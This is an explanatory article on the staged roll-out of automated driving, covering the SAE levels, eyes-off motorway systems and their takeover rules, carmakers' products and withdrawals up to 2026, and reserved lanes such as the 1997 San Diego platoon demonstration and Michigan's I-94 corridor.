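# Staged roll-out of automated driving: driver assistance, motorway automation and dedicated lanes before full autonomy

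## The levels of driving automation and three routes to full autonomy

Driving automation is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle continuously, not just momentarily in an emergency. Many new cars can already hold their lane and their distance on a motorway while the driver watches, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. A car that can drive anywhere a person can is much harder to build. Many governments and carmakers expect to get there in stages. Cars would first assist a driver who supervises them, then drive themselves on motorways or in lanes set aside for them, and only later drive themselves everywhere. (A motorway is a divided road with limited access and no level junctions; Americans call it a freeway or interstate, Germans an Autobahn.) Others would skip the supervised stage.

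### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

Engineers and regulators mostly describe driving automation with a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, created by the engineering society SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the current definitions, which are based on the "dynamic driving task". This task covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. It also excludes warnings and automatic emergency braking, because they act only briefly and don't change the driver's job.

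The levels of driving automation differ mainly in who watches the road and who acts when the system fails or meets a situation it was not built for.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
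| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | The person in the driving seat, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

The levels that matter most to staged plans are easier to follow under plainer names: supervised assistance for Level 2, eyes-off driving for Level 3 and driverless operation for Level 4. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that the system would be able to drive on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could manage.

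Systems from Level 1 to Level 4 work only on the roads and at the speeds, and in the weather and traffic, for which their makers designed them. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. One system might work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with clear lane markings. These limits matter as much as the level. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads, among other traffic and in bad weather, is far harder to engineer than the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades, even though the shuttles count as Level 4. For this reason, SAE International warns against reading the numbers as a ranking or an order of deployment. A plan to move from Level 2 to 3 to 4 is a strategic choice, and the scale is not evidence for it.

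A level also applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so the same vehicle can run at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 an hour later. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the design expects of the human, and no set of outside tests can establish it. The SAE scale has no fractional levels, although the industry uses them. The market analyst S&P Global uses "Level 2+" for advanced systems, many of them hands-free, that still keep the driver responsible, but these are Level 2 on the SAE scale. The law in much of the world also treats them as driver assistance. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for such systems, the system assists the driver without ever replacing them, and the driver remains responsible.

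### One motorway journey at three levels

Suppose a commuter joins a motorway, travels 60 kilometres at up to 130 km/h and then leaves it. On the way, a ladder falls off a lorry ahead, and later the lane markings disappear at roadworks.

With supervised assistance, the car steers and keeps its distance, on some models with the commuter's hands off the wheel, but the commuter must watch the road throughout. When the ladder falls, the commuter has to see it and brake or swerve, whether or not the car reacts, because a Level 2 system by definition fails to recognise some events. If the system switches off at the roadworks, there is no handover, because the commuter was already the driver.

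With eyes-off driving, the commuter may look away and, where traffic law allows, watch a film on the car's screen. The International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) called a system of this kind that works from motorway entrance to exit, on every lane, a "Highway Chauffeur". The car must now deal with a ladder lying in the road, at least for the first seconds. It may then issue a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of eyes-off lane keeping, lists fallen loads, roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings among the unplanned events that call for such a request, and the end of the motorway among the planned ones. The film must stop as soon as the request goes out. SAE International expects the car to keep driving for at least several more seconds while the commuter gets their bearings.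 The commuter may not sleep, and must notice without any request that, say, a tyre has burst.

If the car can no longer drive itself and nobody responds to its request to take over, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop or doing whatever else will reduce the danger. Under the UN regulation, it can stop on the hard shoulder or in its own lane.

With driverless operation, the Forum's "Highway Pilot", the commuter is a passenger and may sleep. The car drives through the roadworks or, if it cannot, brings itself to safety. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that, after a failure, moves the car out of the live lanes before stopping it. As the exit approaches, the car alerts the commuter, who has to drive the last stretch home. If the commuter stays asleep, the car parks somewhere safe and waits.

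That last alert sounds much like a takeover request, but the difference between them is what separates Level 4 from Level 3. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, from the website of the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, distinguishes trips on which you must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from those on which you must do so "in order to reach your destination". An eyes-off driver who ignores the prompt at Level 3 creates a hazard, whereas a passenger who ignores it in a driverless car is only delayed.

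In practice the line is less clear, because regulators demand more of eyes-off cars than the SAE definition does. SAE allows a Level 3 system that can stop safely in only some circumstances. The UN regulation requires the car to attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre whenever the driver fails to respond. So does China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. Eyes-off cars sold under these rules still normally rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is safer than one that nobody is driving, but it is still in danger.

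In June 2026, the UN adopted global rules for systems that handle the entire driving task (UN News, 2026). These newest rules keep the same distinction between features that need a person in reserve and features that do not, as the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a comment on the accompanying guidance, proposes wording to make clear that both types must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place.

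### Cruise control, headway and the share of equipped vehicles

Adaptive cruise control is the most common form of Level 1. A sensor on the car measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the car accelerates or brakes to keep the gap the driver has set. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link through which the vehicles ahead broadcast their speed and braking. The car behind can then begin to brake when its leader does, without waiting for the gap to shrink, so it can follow more closely. Several vehicles linked in this way form a platoon. The International Transport Forum envisaged platoons of two to six cars or lorries.

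How closely vehicles follow decides how many a lane can carry. The usual measure is time headway, the seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next one passing it. Divide 3,600 by the average headway and the result is vehicles per hour:

$$q = \frac{3600}{h}$$

An average headway of 2 seconds gives 1,800 vehicles an hour in one lane, and 1.5 seconds gives 2,400. Headway is measured from front bumper to front bumper, so it is longer than the gap a driver sees, by about 0.2 seconds for a five-metre car at 100 km/h.

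Radio links help only if the vehicle in front has one too. If a share *p* of vehicles is equipped and they are scattered at random through the traffic, an equipped car has another directly ahead of it with probability *p*, and both vehicles are equipped in a proportion *p*² of all following pairs. With one vehicle in five equipped, that is 4% of pairs. This is much of the case for reserving lanes, since gathering the equipped vehicles in one lane immediately raises *p* there, whatever it is on the rest of the road.

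### "Something everywhere" and "everything somewhere"

A 2015 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank at the OECD, distinguished two gradual routes to full automation. Its principal authors were Smith and Joakim Svensson of the lorry maker Volvo Group. The first route, "something everywhere", improves the automation in ordinary cars so that drivers can hand over more and more of the work. The report associated it with the established carmakers. The second, "everything somewhere", starts with vehicles that have no human driver, limits them to a few places where they can handle whatever comes up, and then widens the area. In 2015 this was mostly the strategy of newcomers. VRA's *Regulatory needs and solutions for deployment of Vehicle and Road Automation*, from a European Union project of the same period, used the same two phrases.

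The choice of path also affects who owns the vehicles and who uses them first. On the first path, people go on buying and owning cars much as they do now, and the early adopters are well-off motorists and fleet operators. On the second, an operator owns the vehicles and sells rides, perhaps first to people who cannot drive or cannot afford a car. Carmakers on the first path must also work out how a human can take back control at short notice, a problem the Forum considered unsolved in 2015. Operators on the second path avoid that problem but are limited to small territories and, at the start, low speeds.

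Motorway-first plans have features of both routes. They usually come from carmakers, and they look like "something everywhere" because private cars gain one feature after another. The Forum's own sequence for these cars runs from Level 2 help in traffic jams, through the Highway Chauffeur and then the Highway Pilot, to a car that drives from door to door. But a Highway Pilot does all the driving on one type of road, with no human as backup, which is "everything somewhere" in a privately owned car. Motorways were the obvious place to start because they have fairly uniform design, good maintenance, orderly traffic and hardly any pedestrians or cyclists, although speeds are high.

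The mixture is possible because a maker can extend automation in two ways, by shifting more of the driving task from the human to the system or by letting the system do the same task in more places. SAE International acknowledges that its scale combines these two dimensions into a single sequence of levels, which is one reason people often mean different things by "the next level".

### Three routes

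One route is to *extend driver assistance*. Established carmakers such as BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Ford and General Motors favour it, as does Tesla in its own way. They aim to sell supervised assistance widely, improve it, and let drivers look away on motorways once the system is good enough. Each step is a product that people will pay for, and the driver remains as a safeguard in the meantime. Progress has been uneven. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that BMW and Mercedes-Benz were pulling back from their first eyes-off systems while hands-free supervised ones spread.

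One route changes the road as well as the car, by reserving lanes for automated or connected vehicles, either permanently or at certain hours. Its supporters are chiefly road authorities and some traffic engineers. In a dedicated lane, these vehicles don't have to deal with unpredictable human drivers and can travel close together. Japan has tried such a lane at night for lorries. The International Transport Forum judged that converting existing motorways would probably cost too much and might prove unnecessary. It saw better prospects on new roads in fast-urbanising countries, in lanes already reserved for cars with several occupants, and on roads with very heavy lorry traffic.

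*Start driverless in limited areas.* Technology companies such as Waymo, the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent company, skip the supervised product and design their vehicles from the outset to drive without a human backup. They put trained staff behind the wheel at first and run the service in a limited area that they gradually expand. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a report for Washington DC's transport department, found that most commercial deployments in the United States now operate at Level 4.

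A company or government can combine these routes. Driverless motorway lorries, which Buckley and colleagues report in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, have no human in reserve, as in the third route, but begin on motorways, as in the first. They would also be well suited to a reserved lane if one were built.

The three camps still disagree mostly about facts. Extending driver assistance depends on whether people can supervise a system that seldom errs, or take back the wheel within seconds of looking up from a film. Starting on motorways requires showing that they are easier for automated vehicles than city streets, even though a sudden stop that would be harmless at 30 km/h can kill at 130. Reserving a lane makes sense only if automated vehicles need something from the road that ordinary lanes lack. The case for it also depends on how much automated vehicles can increase road capacity in mixed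 traffic, and on how large their share must be to justify taking a lane from other drivers. Each route needs different changes to the law on who may look away and who is liable after a crash. Emissions are also disputed, because smoother traffic saves fuel but more restful journeys may tempt people to travel farther.

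## Route one: extending driver assistance to eyes-off motorway driving

### The case for one step at a time

Carmakers' first argument for this route is that a motorway assistant earns money from the day it goes on sale, which helps pay for the next system, whereas a car that can drive itself anywhere earns nothing until it is finished. General Motors (GM) has gone furthest with this approach. Its hands-free motorway system, Super Cruise, had more than 620,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, 80% more than a year earlier, according to the electric-car news site InsideEVs. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026), a Reuters story, cites estimates by the consultancy PwC that carmakers earn about 10% on selling a vehicle and 30% to 40% on software services.

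However, only 30% to 40% of customers keep paying for the subscription after their three prepaid years end, according to a company statement marking one billion hands-free miles (GM, 2026).

People also need practice to learn to trust the car. By GM's count, more than half of Super Cruise drivers use it every week. Mandi Damman, GM's chief engineer for autonomous and electric vehicles, recalled instinctively watching the road on development rides in the eyes-off car, an instinct that faded only with repeated experience (Jennings, 2026, *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028*). Drivers who have spent years with their hands off the wheel should find it easier to look away, but this helps only if they don't start looking away too early, which is a question for the research on driver attention.

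Fleets of assisted cars also supply data. Nearly 750,000 vehicles across 23 models had Super Cruise by April 2026, and GM uses their recordings to train its models and plan the eyes-off system. According to GM (2025), customers had driven 700 million hands-free miles without a reported crash "attributed to the system". A driver was watching during all of those miles, so they show how often the car and driver together crashed, and much less about what the car would have done alone. The eyes-off system will also rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of laser light, which today's Super Cruise cars don't have. The recordings are good evidence of what happens on American roads but weaker evidence of how the new car will respond to it.

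Eyes-off driving starts on motorways because they are the simplest roads to drive on. Jennings reports that GM hopes to extend it to whole journeys, from one driveway to another.

Regulators built their rules along the same lines. The UNECE calls its regulation on eyes-off lane keeping a "first regulatory step". The regulation originally capped speed at 60 km/h, but has allowed 130 km/h since January 2023. Hardly any eyes-off cars were on the road by then, so the higher limit can't have been based on much experience with the lower one. The UN wrote a separate regulation for supervised assistance, to fill what the text on the EU's EUR-Lex database calls an "existing regulatory gap". Older steering rules did not accommodate the newer features, and regulators wanted to approve a variety of them without prescribing the technology.

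### How a hands-free motorway assistant works

Audi's large Q9, which went on sale in 2026, is a typical example. According to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving*, the car first uses satellite positioning to check whether it is on a stretch of motorway that Audi has approved. If it is, the instrument display shows a prompt to switch the system on. GM does the same with a map of more than 750,000 miles of American and Canadian roads that it made using lidar.

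Once the driver accepts, a long-range radar at the front and smaller ones at the sides track the distance and speed of other vehicles, and a camera behind the windscreen reads the lane markings. The car then steers, accelerates and brakes at speeds up to 130 km/h in Germany and 85 mph (137 km/h) in North America. To overtake, the driver taps the indicator and the car changes lane when the gap is safe. BMW's version suggests the lane change itself, and the driver confirms by glancing at the door mirror.

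Another camera, on the Audi's steering column, watches the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings, and if these don't work it brings itself to a controlled stop. An eyes-off car follows a similar sequence, but here the warnings are meant to get the driver watching the road again, because only the driver can be relied on to notice a ladder in it. Having the driver watch also keeps the car cheap, because the maker can leave out much of the extra sensing and backup hardware that eyes-off driving requires.

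### How an eyes-off system takes over and hands back

In an eyes-off car, the driver may not be watching the road when a part fails, so the manufacturer has to build in backups. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot uses more than 35 sensors, including cameras, radar, ultrasound and lidar. These work on different physical principles, so conditions that blind one type may not blind another. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) adds that the company duplicates the steering, braking and electrical systems, and that a detailed map and a special positioning system locate the car in its lane to within a few centimetres.

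The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and the UN regulation allows it to start only under certain conditions. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather must be within the system's limits. The system must have passed its self-check, and the data recorder, which stores when the driver or the system was driving, must be running. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. If any of these conditions lapses during the drive, the car normally has to prompt the driver to take over at once.

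The car treats the driver as available only if at least two different signs, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or a touch on the controls, have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver could respond. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a takeover request. The driver can therefore watch a film but not sleep. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt also triggers a request.

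When a collision is imminent, for example because a car has cut in, there is no time for a takeover request. The system has to brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if that is at least as safe, and then carry on driving.

When the system needs the driver to take over, the regulation requires it to give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a shaking seat or a tug on the belt. Meanwhile the car keeps driving, and it may slow down. Before it hands over control, the car checks that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors. It must then give up almost all control. The regulation forbids it to switch to ordinary lane-keeping assistance at this point, presumably so that no driver believes the car is still steering when it is not.

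If the driver does nothing, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre. The hazard lights come on and the car slows. It is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It can pull onto the hard shoulder only if it can change lanes by itself. The system will not work again until someone restarts the car.

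At speed *v*, in metres per second, a car that holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at that rate covers a distance of

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

before it stands still. To the nearest five metres, this gives:

| Speed | Distance during the ten seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 165 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 265 m | 85 m | 350 m |
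| 130 km/h | 360 m | 165 m | 525 m |

For an event that the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires a takeover request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h that means more than half a kilometre ahead, so the car needs a map that shows where the motorway ends. For an unexpected event, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, then manage alone until the driver responds or it has stopped. The faster it travels, the more road it has to handle in that time, which is a large part of why the first eyes-off cars were slow.

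The driver is not guaranteed ten seconds either, because the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin immediately after a severe failure of the system or the car, such as a loss of electrical power.

### Eyes-off cars on sale, 2021 to 2026

Audi presented an eyes-off system for traffic jams on its A8 saloon in 2017 but abandoned it a few years later. Honda supplied the first such system to customers in March 2021, when it leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan that could drive themselves in motorway jams at up to 50 km/h.

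Mercedes followed with Drive Pilot, which Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved for speeds up to 60 km/h. The company put it on the S-Class in 2022, and the car started at €126,830, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*. In the United States, Drive Pilot arrived in 2023 on some motorways in California and Nevada. It worked there only in good weather and behind another vehicle, and the driver had ten seconds to take back control, according to the electric-car site EVMagz. In December 2024 the German authority approved a version for up to 95 km/h across the country's 13,191 km motorway network. This version also worked by following a vehicle ahead, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz increases top speed of its Level 3 automated driving system*. The option still cost from €5,950, and drivers who already had the system got the faster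 software free.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 reached German customers in March 2024 as a €6,000 option on the 7 Series. Drivers could answer emails or stream a video at up to 60 km/h, and BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* presented it as the first system of its kind that also worked in the dark. According to the enthusiasts' site BMWBLOG, it did not work in rain, in roadworks, at toll plazas or below 3°C, and German commuters meet most of these conditions in winter.

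Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its eyes-off system, AutoDrive, in 2025. S&P Global attributes the decision to high cost, the difficulty of validating the system, and limited interest from buyers.

In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class. Its spokesperson Tobias Mueller said this was because customers got only a limited benefit from the system and it was expensive to develop, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops 'Eyes-Off' From Upcoming S-Class Refresh*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites changes among Mercedes' suppliers.

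BMW dropped its system from the 7 Series that spring. A spokesperson blamed limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. At its annual conference in March, BMW said demand was "not at a stage where we could be profitable" and that it would return to higher levels of automation once it had a workable business model.

Both companies replaced eyes-off driving with supervised assistance. BMW's new system, introduced on the electric iX3, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. It costs €1,450, including an assistant for city streets that stops at red lights. Its approval under the UN rules for supervised assistance lets BMW offer it in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*.

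| System | What the driver may do | Top speed | Where | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, 2021 | Look away | 50 km/h | Japan | Lease only, 100 cars |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, 2022–2026 | Look away | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Germany; parts of California and Nevada | From €5,950 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3, 2024–2026 | Look away | 60 km/h | Germany | €6,000 |
| BMW hands-free assistant on the iX3 | Let go of the wheel but keep watching | 130 km/h | 60 countries | €1,450 |

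Hands-free systems are still spreading. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) reports that Mercedes plans to let selected Californian customers try its system in December 2026, at up to 85 mph on approved roads, with a wider American release in spring 2027. Ford aims to put a hands-free system in an electric pickup priced at $28,350, according to *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026). That is less than a quarter of what the cheapest S-Class cost when Drive Pilot was new.

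### The plans that remain

GM has the most ambitious plan. It intends to offer eyes-off motorway driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large and expensive electric SUV. In October 2026 it said it would add its pickups and other large SUVs, which it sells in quantity, but gave no date. Supervised tests began on motorways in California and Michigan in March 2026, with trained drivers ready to step in. According to GM's chief executive, the test vehicles had covered more than five million miles by October (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The Escalade IQ will have lidar and backup steering, braking, computing and electrical power, so existing Super Cruise cars probably won't get the feature through a software update. GM has not said what it will cost.

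Volkswagen announced in October 2026 that it had a permit to test eyes-off cars on public roads in Hefei, a Chinese city where it has a large research centre. The permit does not allow sales, and Volkswagen has not disclosed how many cars it will test or which roads they may use, according to Lambert (2026), *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. The software comes from a joint venture with the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics and also drives the equivalent of five million kilometres a day in simulation. Volkswagen plans to offer customers eyes-off driving in the second half of 2027, starting with two electric models sold only in China, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026).

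China's industry ministry approved the country's first eyes-off cars in December 2025. The Changan Deepal SL03 may drive itself in jams at up to 50 km/h, in a single lane, on Chongqing's inner ring road and a few of the city's other urban expressways. The Arcfox Alpha S may do so at up to 80 km/h on sections of three motorways in Beijing, including one that serves Daxing airport. Chinese drivers may gain less from the feature than Germans did because, according to S&P Global, China prohibits taking the hands off the wheel even in eyes-off cars.

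Mercedes is also still developing automated driving. Its representatives told the trade publication WardsAuto that engineers were moving to a future eyes-off system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and to a driverless S-Class already on trial as a robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

### Too little to sell, or the wrong step?

BMW and Mercedes withdrew their eyes-off options because they were poor value, even for drivers who liked the idea, and the carmakers' own statements support this explanation. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that let drivers look away in traffic jams on dry German motorways. For about a quarter of that price, its drivers can now let go of the wheel at 130 km/h in dozens of countries. Neither carmaker blamed crashes or trouble getting drivers to take back control, and both have left open the possibility of offering a better version.

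Mercedes's experience fits this explanation less well, because it paused the product about a year after raising the limit from 60 to 95 km/h at no extra charge. That may still have been too slow. The car must follow another vehicle, and 95 km/h is closer to the 80 km/h limit for German lorries than to the speed of most cars. But a 130 km/h system still has the costs of lidar, duplicated brakes and manufacturer liability, and it also needs sensors that see farther. S&P Global expects supervised systems to grow much faster than eyes-off ones until 2030, although it thinks cheaper sensors and better software will improve the odds for later eyes-off cars.

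The supervised systems also make eyes-off driving harder to sell, because it adds less as they improve. It still gives drivers time to do something else, and GM is betting that they will pay for that.

Some other industry executives doubt the step itself because they think passing control back and forth between car and driver raises awkward questions of safety and liability and may not interest enough buyers, Claims Journal reports. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, seems to share part of this doubt. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," he said in October 2026. He argued that a gap separates systems that need a human ready to take over from those that don't, and that GM intends to jump it.

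It isn't clear yet that GM will skip the step between supervised assistance and driverless operation on motorways. Motor1's *GM Super Cruise Just Reached A Major Milestone* describes the 2028 system as Level 3 and reports that GM is working on an alert to make drivers ready to take control. Early accounts had the driver taking over for off-ramps, but that doesn't settle the question, since a driverless car can also need its owner to drive the last stretch home. Whether the system counts as driverless will depend on what the car does when the driver ignores the alert. If it can always bring itself to safety, GM will have skipped the middle step. If it needs the driver to reach safety, it is an eyes-off car, whatever GM calls it. As of July 2026, GM had not published all the takeover rules.

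I think buyers have so far rejected a product limited to low speeds and good weather. That is weak evidence of how they would respond to eyes-off driving at normal motorway speed, because nobody has yet sold it.

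## Route two: reserving motorway lanes for automated vehicles

### The case for a separate lane

BMW and Mercedes-Benz made eyes-off driving manageable by restricting it to certain speeds and weather, but few customers wanted to pay for such a limited system. Supporters of dedicated lanes would restrict the traffic instead. Much of the difficulty of motorway driving for a computer comes from human drivers, who cut in without signalling or brake suddenly to read a sign. If a road authority keeps them out of one lane, every vehicle in it is driven by software and can warn those behind by radio before it brakes.

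Michigan has planned a lane partly for this reason. According to the Michigan Department of Transportation's *Frequently asked questions* about the project, roads are complex and unpredictable for human drivers and automated systems, and a specially equipped lane can simplify driving for both.

A reserved lane should also let automated vehicles follow one another more closely. In 2021 a string of automated lorries, linked by cooperative adaptive cruise control, followed a lorry with a human driver along 15 km of Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway. The test succeeded, but it showed how easily ordinary traffic can break up a platoon. Other motorists could drive into the gaps, and where the motorway lost a lane the whole string had to move over, according to David Jen in the magazine *Civil Engineering*. A car that cuts in usually has no matching radio, so the lorry behind has to rely on its own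 sensors and leave a longer gap. SoftBank, a Japanese company that develops the radio links, has looked at gaps of 4 m and even 2 m. At 80 km/h a lorry covers 4 m in less than a fifth of a second, far quicker than any human driver could react. Such close following depends on the share of equipped vehicles in the lane, which reserving it would also raise.

Many developers don't want to depend on reserved lanes or other road improvements. TuSimple, which began testing driverless lorry technology on the Shin-Tomei in 2023, told Jen that it assumed the road would need no improvements. If developers like TuSimple are right, software will let automated vehicles cope with human drivers without a separate lane, and the case for reserving one depends mostly on letting vehicles travel closer together.

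### The American automated highway, 1991–1998

American engineers worked out that case in detail in the 1990s. In a 1991 transport law, Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with the goal of operating an automated road or test track by 1997. The department formed the National Automated Highway System Consortium in 1994. Its members included General Motors, Lockheed Martin, California's transport department, Carnegie Mellon University and PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley.

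In August 1997 the consortium gave visitors rides on a 7.6-mile (12 km) stretch of car-pool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego, with no other traffic in them. In the best-known demonstration, eight Buick LeSabres drove in single file at motorway speed, 6.5 m apart, with nobody steering or braking. Engineers had set magnets into the road surface every 1.2 m along the middle of the lane. Sensors under each car's bumpers measured the magnetic field, which gave the car's distance from the centre line. Some magnets had their north pole up and others their south, in a pattern that encoded the curves ahead. Radar measured the gap to the next car, and a radio link carried the speed and acceleration of the cars in front.

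PATH kept the cars in a platoon very close together and the platoons far apart because of a calculation about crashes. If a car 6.5 m ahead brakes as hard as it can, the car behind may hit it, but so soon that the two are still travelling at nearly the same speed. With 60 m between them, the second car has time to stop. The distances that human drivers normally keep are dangerous because they are long enough for a large difference in speed to build up but too short to avoid the collision.

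A lane's capacity follows from the length of road that each platoon occupies. With *N* cars of length *L* in a platoon, a gap *s* between cars, a gap *D* between platoons and a speed *v* in metres per second, the number of vehicles per hour is

$$q = \frac{3600\,v\,N}{N L + (N-1)s + D}$$

A lane of eight-car platoons travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s), with five-metre cars 6.5 m apart and 60 m between platoons, would carry about 5,700 vehicles an hour. PATH deducted a quarter to allow for cars joining and leaving, which left about 4,300, roughly twice what one lane carries with human drivers. Nearly all of the gain comes from the platoons. A lane of single automated cars 60 m apart would carry only about 1,600 an hour, fewer than an ordinary busy lane, while platoons of fifteen would reach about 6,900 before the deduction. These figures assume that every car in the lane has the equipment.

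The Department of Transportation withdrew its support soon after the demonstration, before the consortium had settled on a design. Research money was tight, and a working automated motorway was probably decades away. The department moved on to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which backed collision warnings and other aids that drivers could use on existing roads within a few years.

The programme also had no obvious way to get from a demonstration to everyday use. Drivers had no reason to buy a car that steered by magnets until a state had buried magnets in its roads, and states had no reason to bury them until people owned such cars. Carnegie Mellon's vehicles at the same event, which included city buses, steered by camera and needed no magnets. Later developers mostly followed that approach.

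### Interstate 94 in Michigan

Some road engineers returned to the idea in the 2020s, this time starting with existing lanes. *Managed Lanes* (2023), a conference session organised through the American Transportation Research Board, considered whether lanes with restricted access could be an "incubator" for automated vehicles. Jim Misener of the chipmaker Qualcomm spoke on the lessons of the 1990s programme, and a speaker from Cavnue, a company that builds roads fitted with sensors, argued for dedicated infrastructure for automated freight.

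The most advanced American plan is in Michigan, where Cavnue won a state contract in 2020 to design a lane of about 39 miles (63 km) in each direction on Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. Sensors, cameras and radio equipment on poles in the median would detect hazards and report them to connected cars and the road authority. The state would build the longest part first, 26 miles between the US-23 junction and Oakwood Boulevard, then add 8 miles at the Detroit end and 4 at the Ann Arbor end.

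The plan would convert the existing left lane, which in America is nearest the median. *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*, the state's summary of the project, says planners rejected the right lane because using it would have complicated traffic at the slip roads. There was too little land to add a lane or to run one along the whole inside shoulder. Flexible posts would probably separate the lane from the others. Drivers would enter and leave through openings at least 2,000 feet (610 m) long, with one between every existing entry and exit slip road.

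A car at 70 mph covers 610 m in about 20 seconds. In that time, an automated vehicle leaving the lane has to find a gap among human drivers, who may be slowing for their own exit. Even a fully reserved lane would separate it from human drivers only between the openings. Breakdowns are also a problem because a stalled car behind a line of posts blocks every vehicle following it. Where there is a left shoulder, the state intends to keep it as a refuge.

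At first anybody could drive in the lane. The state may later restrict it to connected and automated vehicles, once their use of the lane passes a threshold. It says it will set this threshold after studies that include traffic and revenue modelling.

Revenue matters because Cavnue is paying. The state said that it had contributed only staff time, that Cavnue had funded the design, permit and environmental work, and that private money was expected to cover construction. Cavnue announced in a press release that it and the state had agreed a term sheet, an outline of terms that comes before a contract, under which Cavnue would fund, build and operate the corridor (Cavnue, 2024). The contract would run for 50 years, according to Cavnue (2025).

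A lane that everyone uses free of charge earns nothing, so Cavnue needs another source of income. Michigan has raised the possibility of an optional fee, collected electronically, for drivers of automated vehicles who want the lane's full benefits. A 2021 state law allows such a fee, but charging it on an interstate would also need federal approval. If Cavnue comes to rely on these fees, it will have a financial interest in a low threshold for reserving the lane, which would exclude other drivers sooner.

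The plan does not include lorries, although they are among the first vehicles to drive themselves on American motorways. State law keeps them in the right lane along this corridor, where they make up less than a tenth of the traffic. The state mentions automated freight in its longer-term vision, after buses and shuttles, but doesn't explain how lorries would use a left-hand lane that the law closes to them.

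#### The pilot and what followed

In 2024 Cavnue and the state opened a pilot on 3 miles (5 km) of the westbound left lane, between Belleville and Rawsonville roads. The lane has flexible posts, new markings, a high-friction surface and poles, which are 200 m apart according to Axios' *First look* (2024). The system is meant to give vehicles information about the road a mile or two ahead, beyond the range of their own sensors.

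The pilot did little to separate automated traffic from the rest. Roads & Bridges, a trade magazine, reported that motorists other than lorry drivers could use the lane as usual, except when crews closed it for tests with dedicated vehicles between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays. When the lane opened, the radio station Michigan Public (2024) reported that the technology was aimed at cars with supervised assistance. The pilot could therefore show whether a road can send useful warnings to cars whose drivers are already paying attention, but very little about platoons or driving without a human.

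The larger project passed its main federal review in April 2025. The Federal Highway Administration's *Notice of Final Federal Agency Actions on Proposed Highway Project in Michigan* (2025) records the agency's finding that the corridor would have no significant environmental impact, and sets a deadline of 29 September for court challenges.

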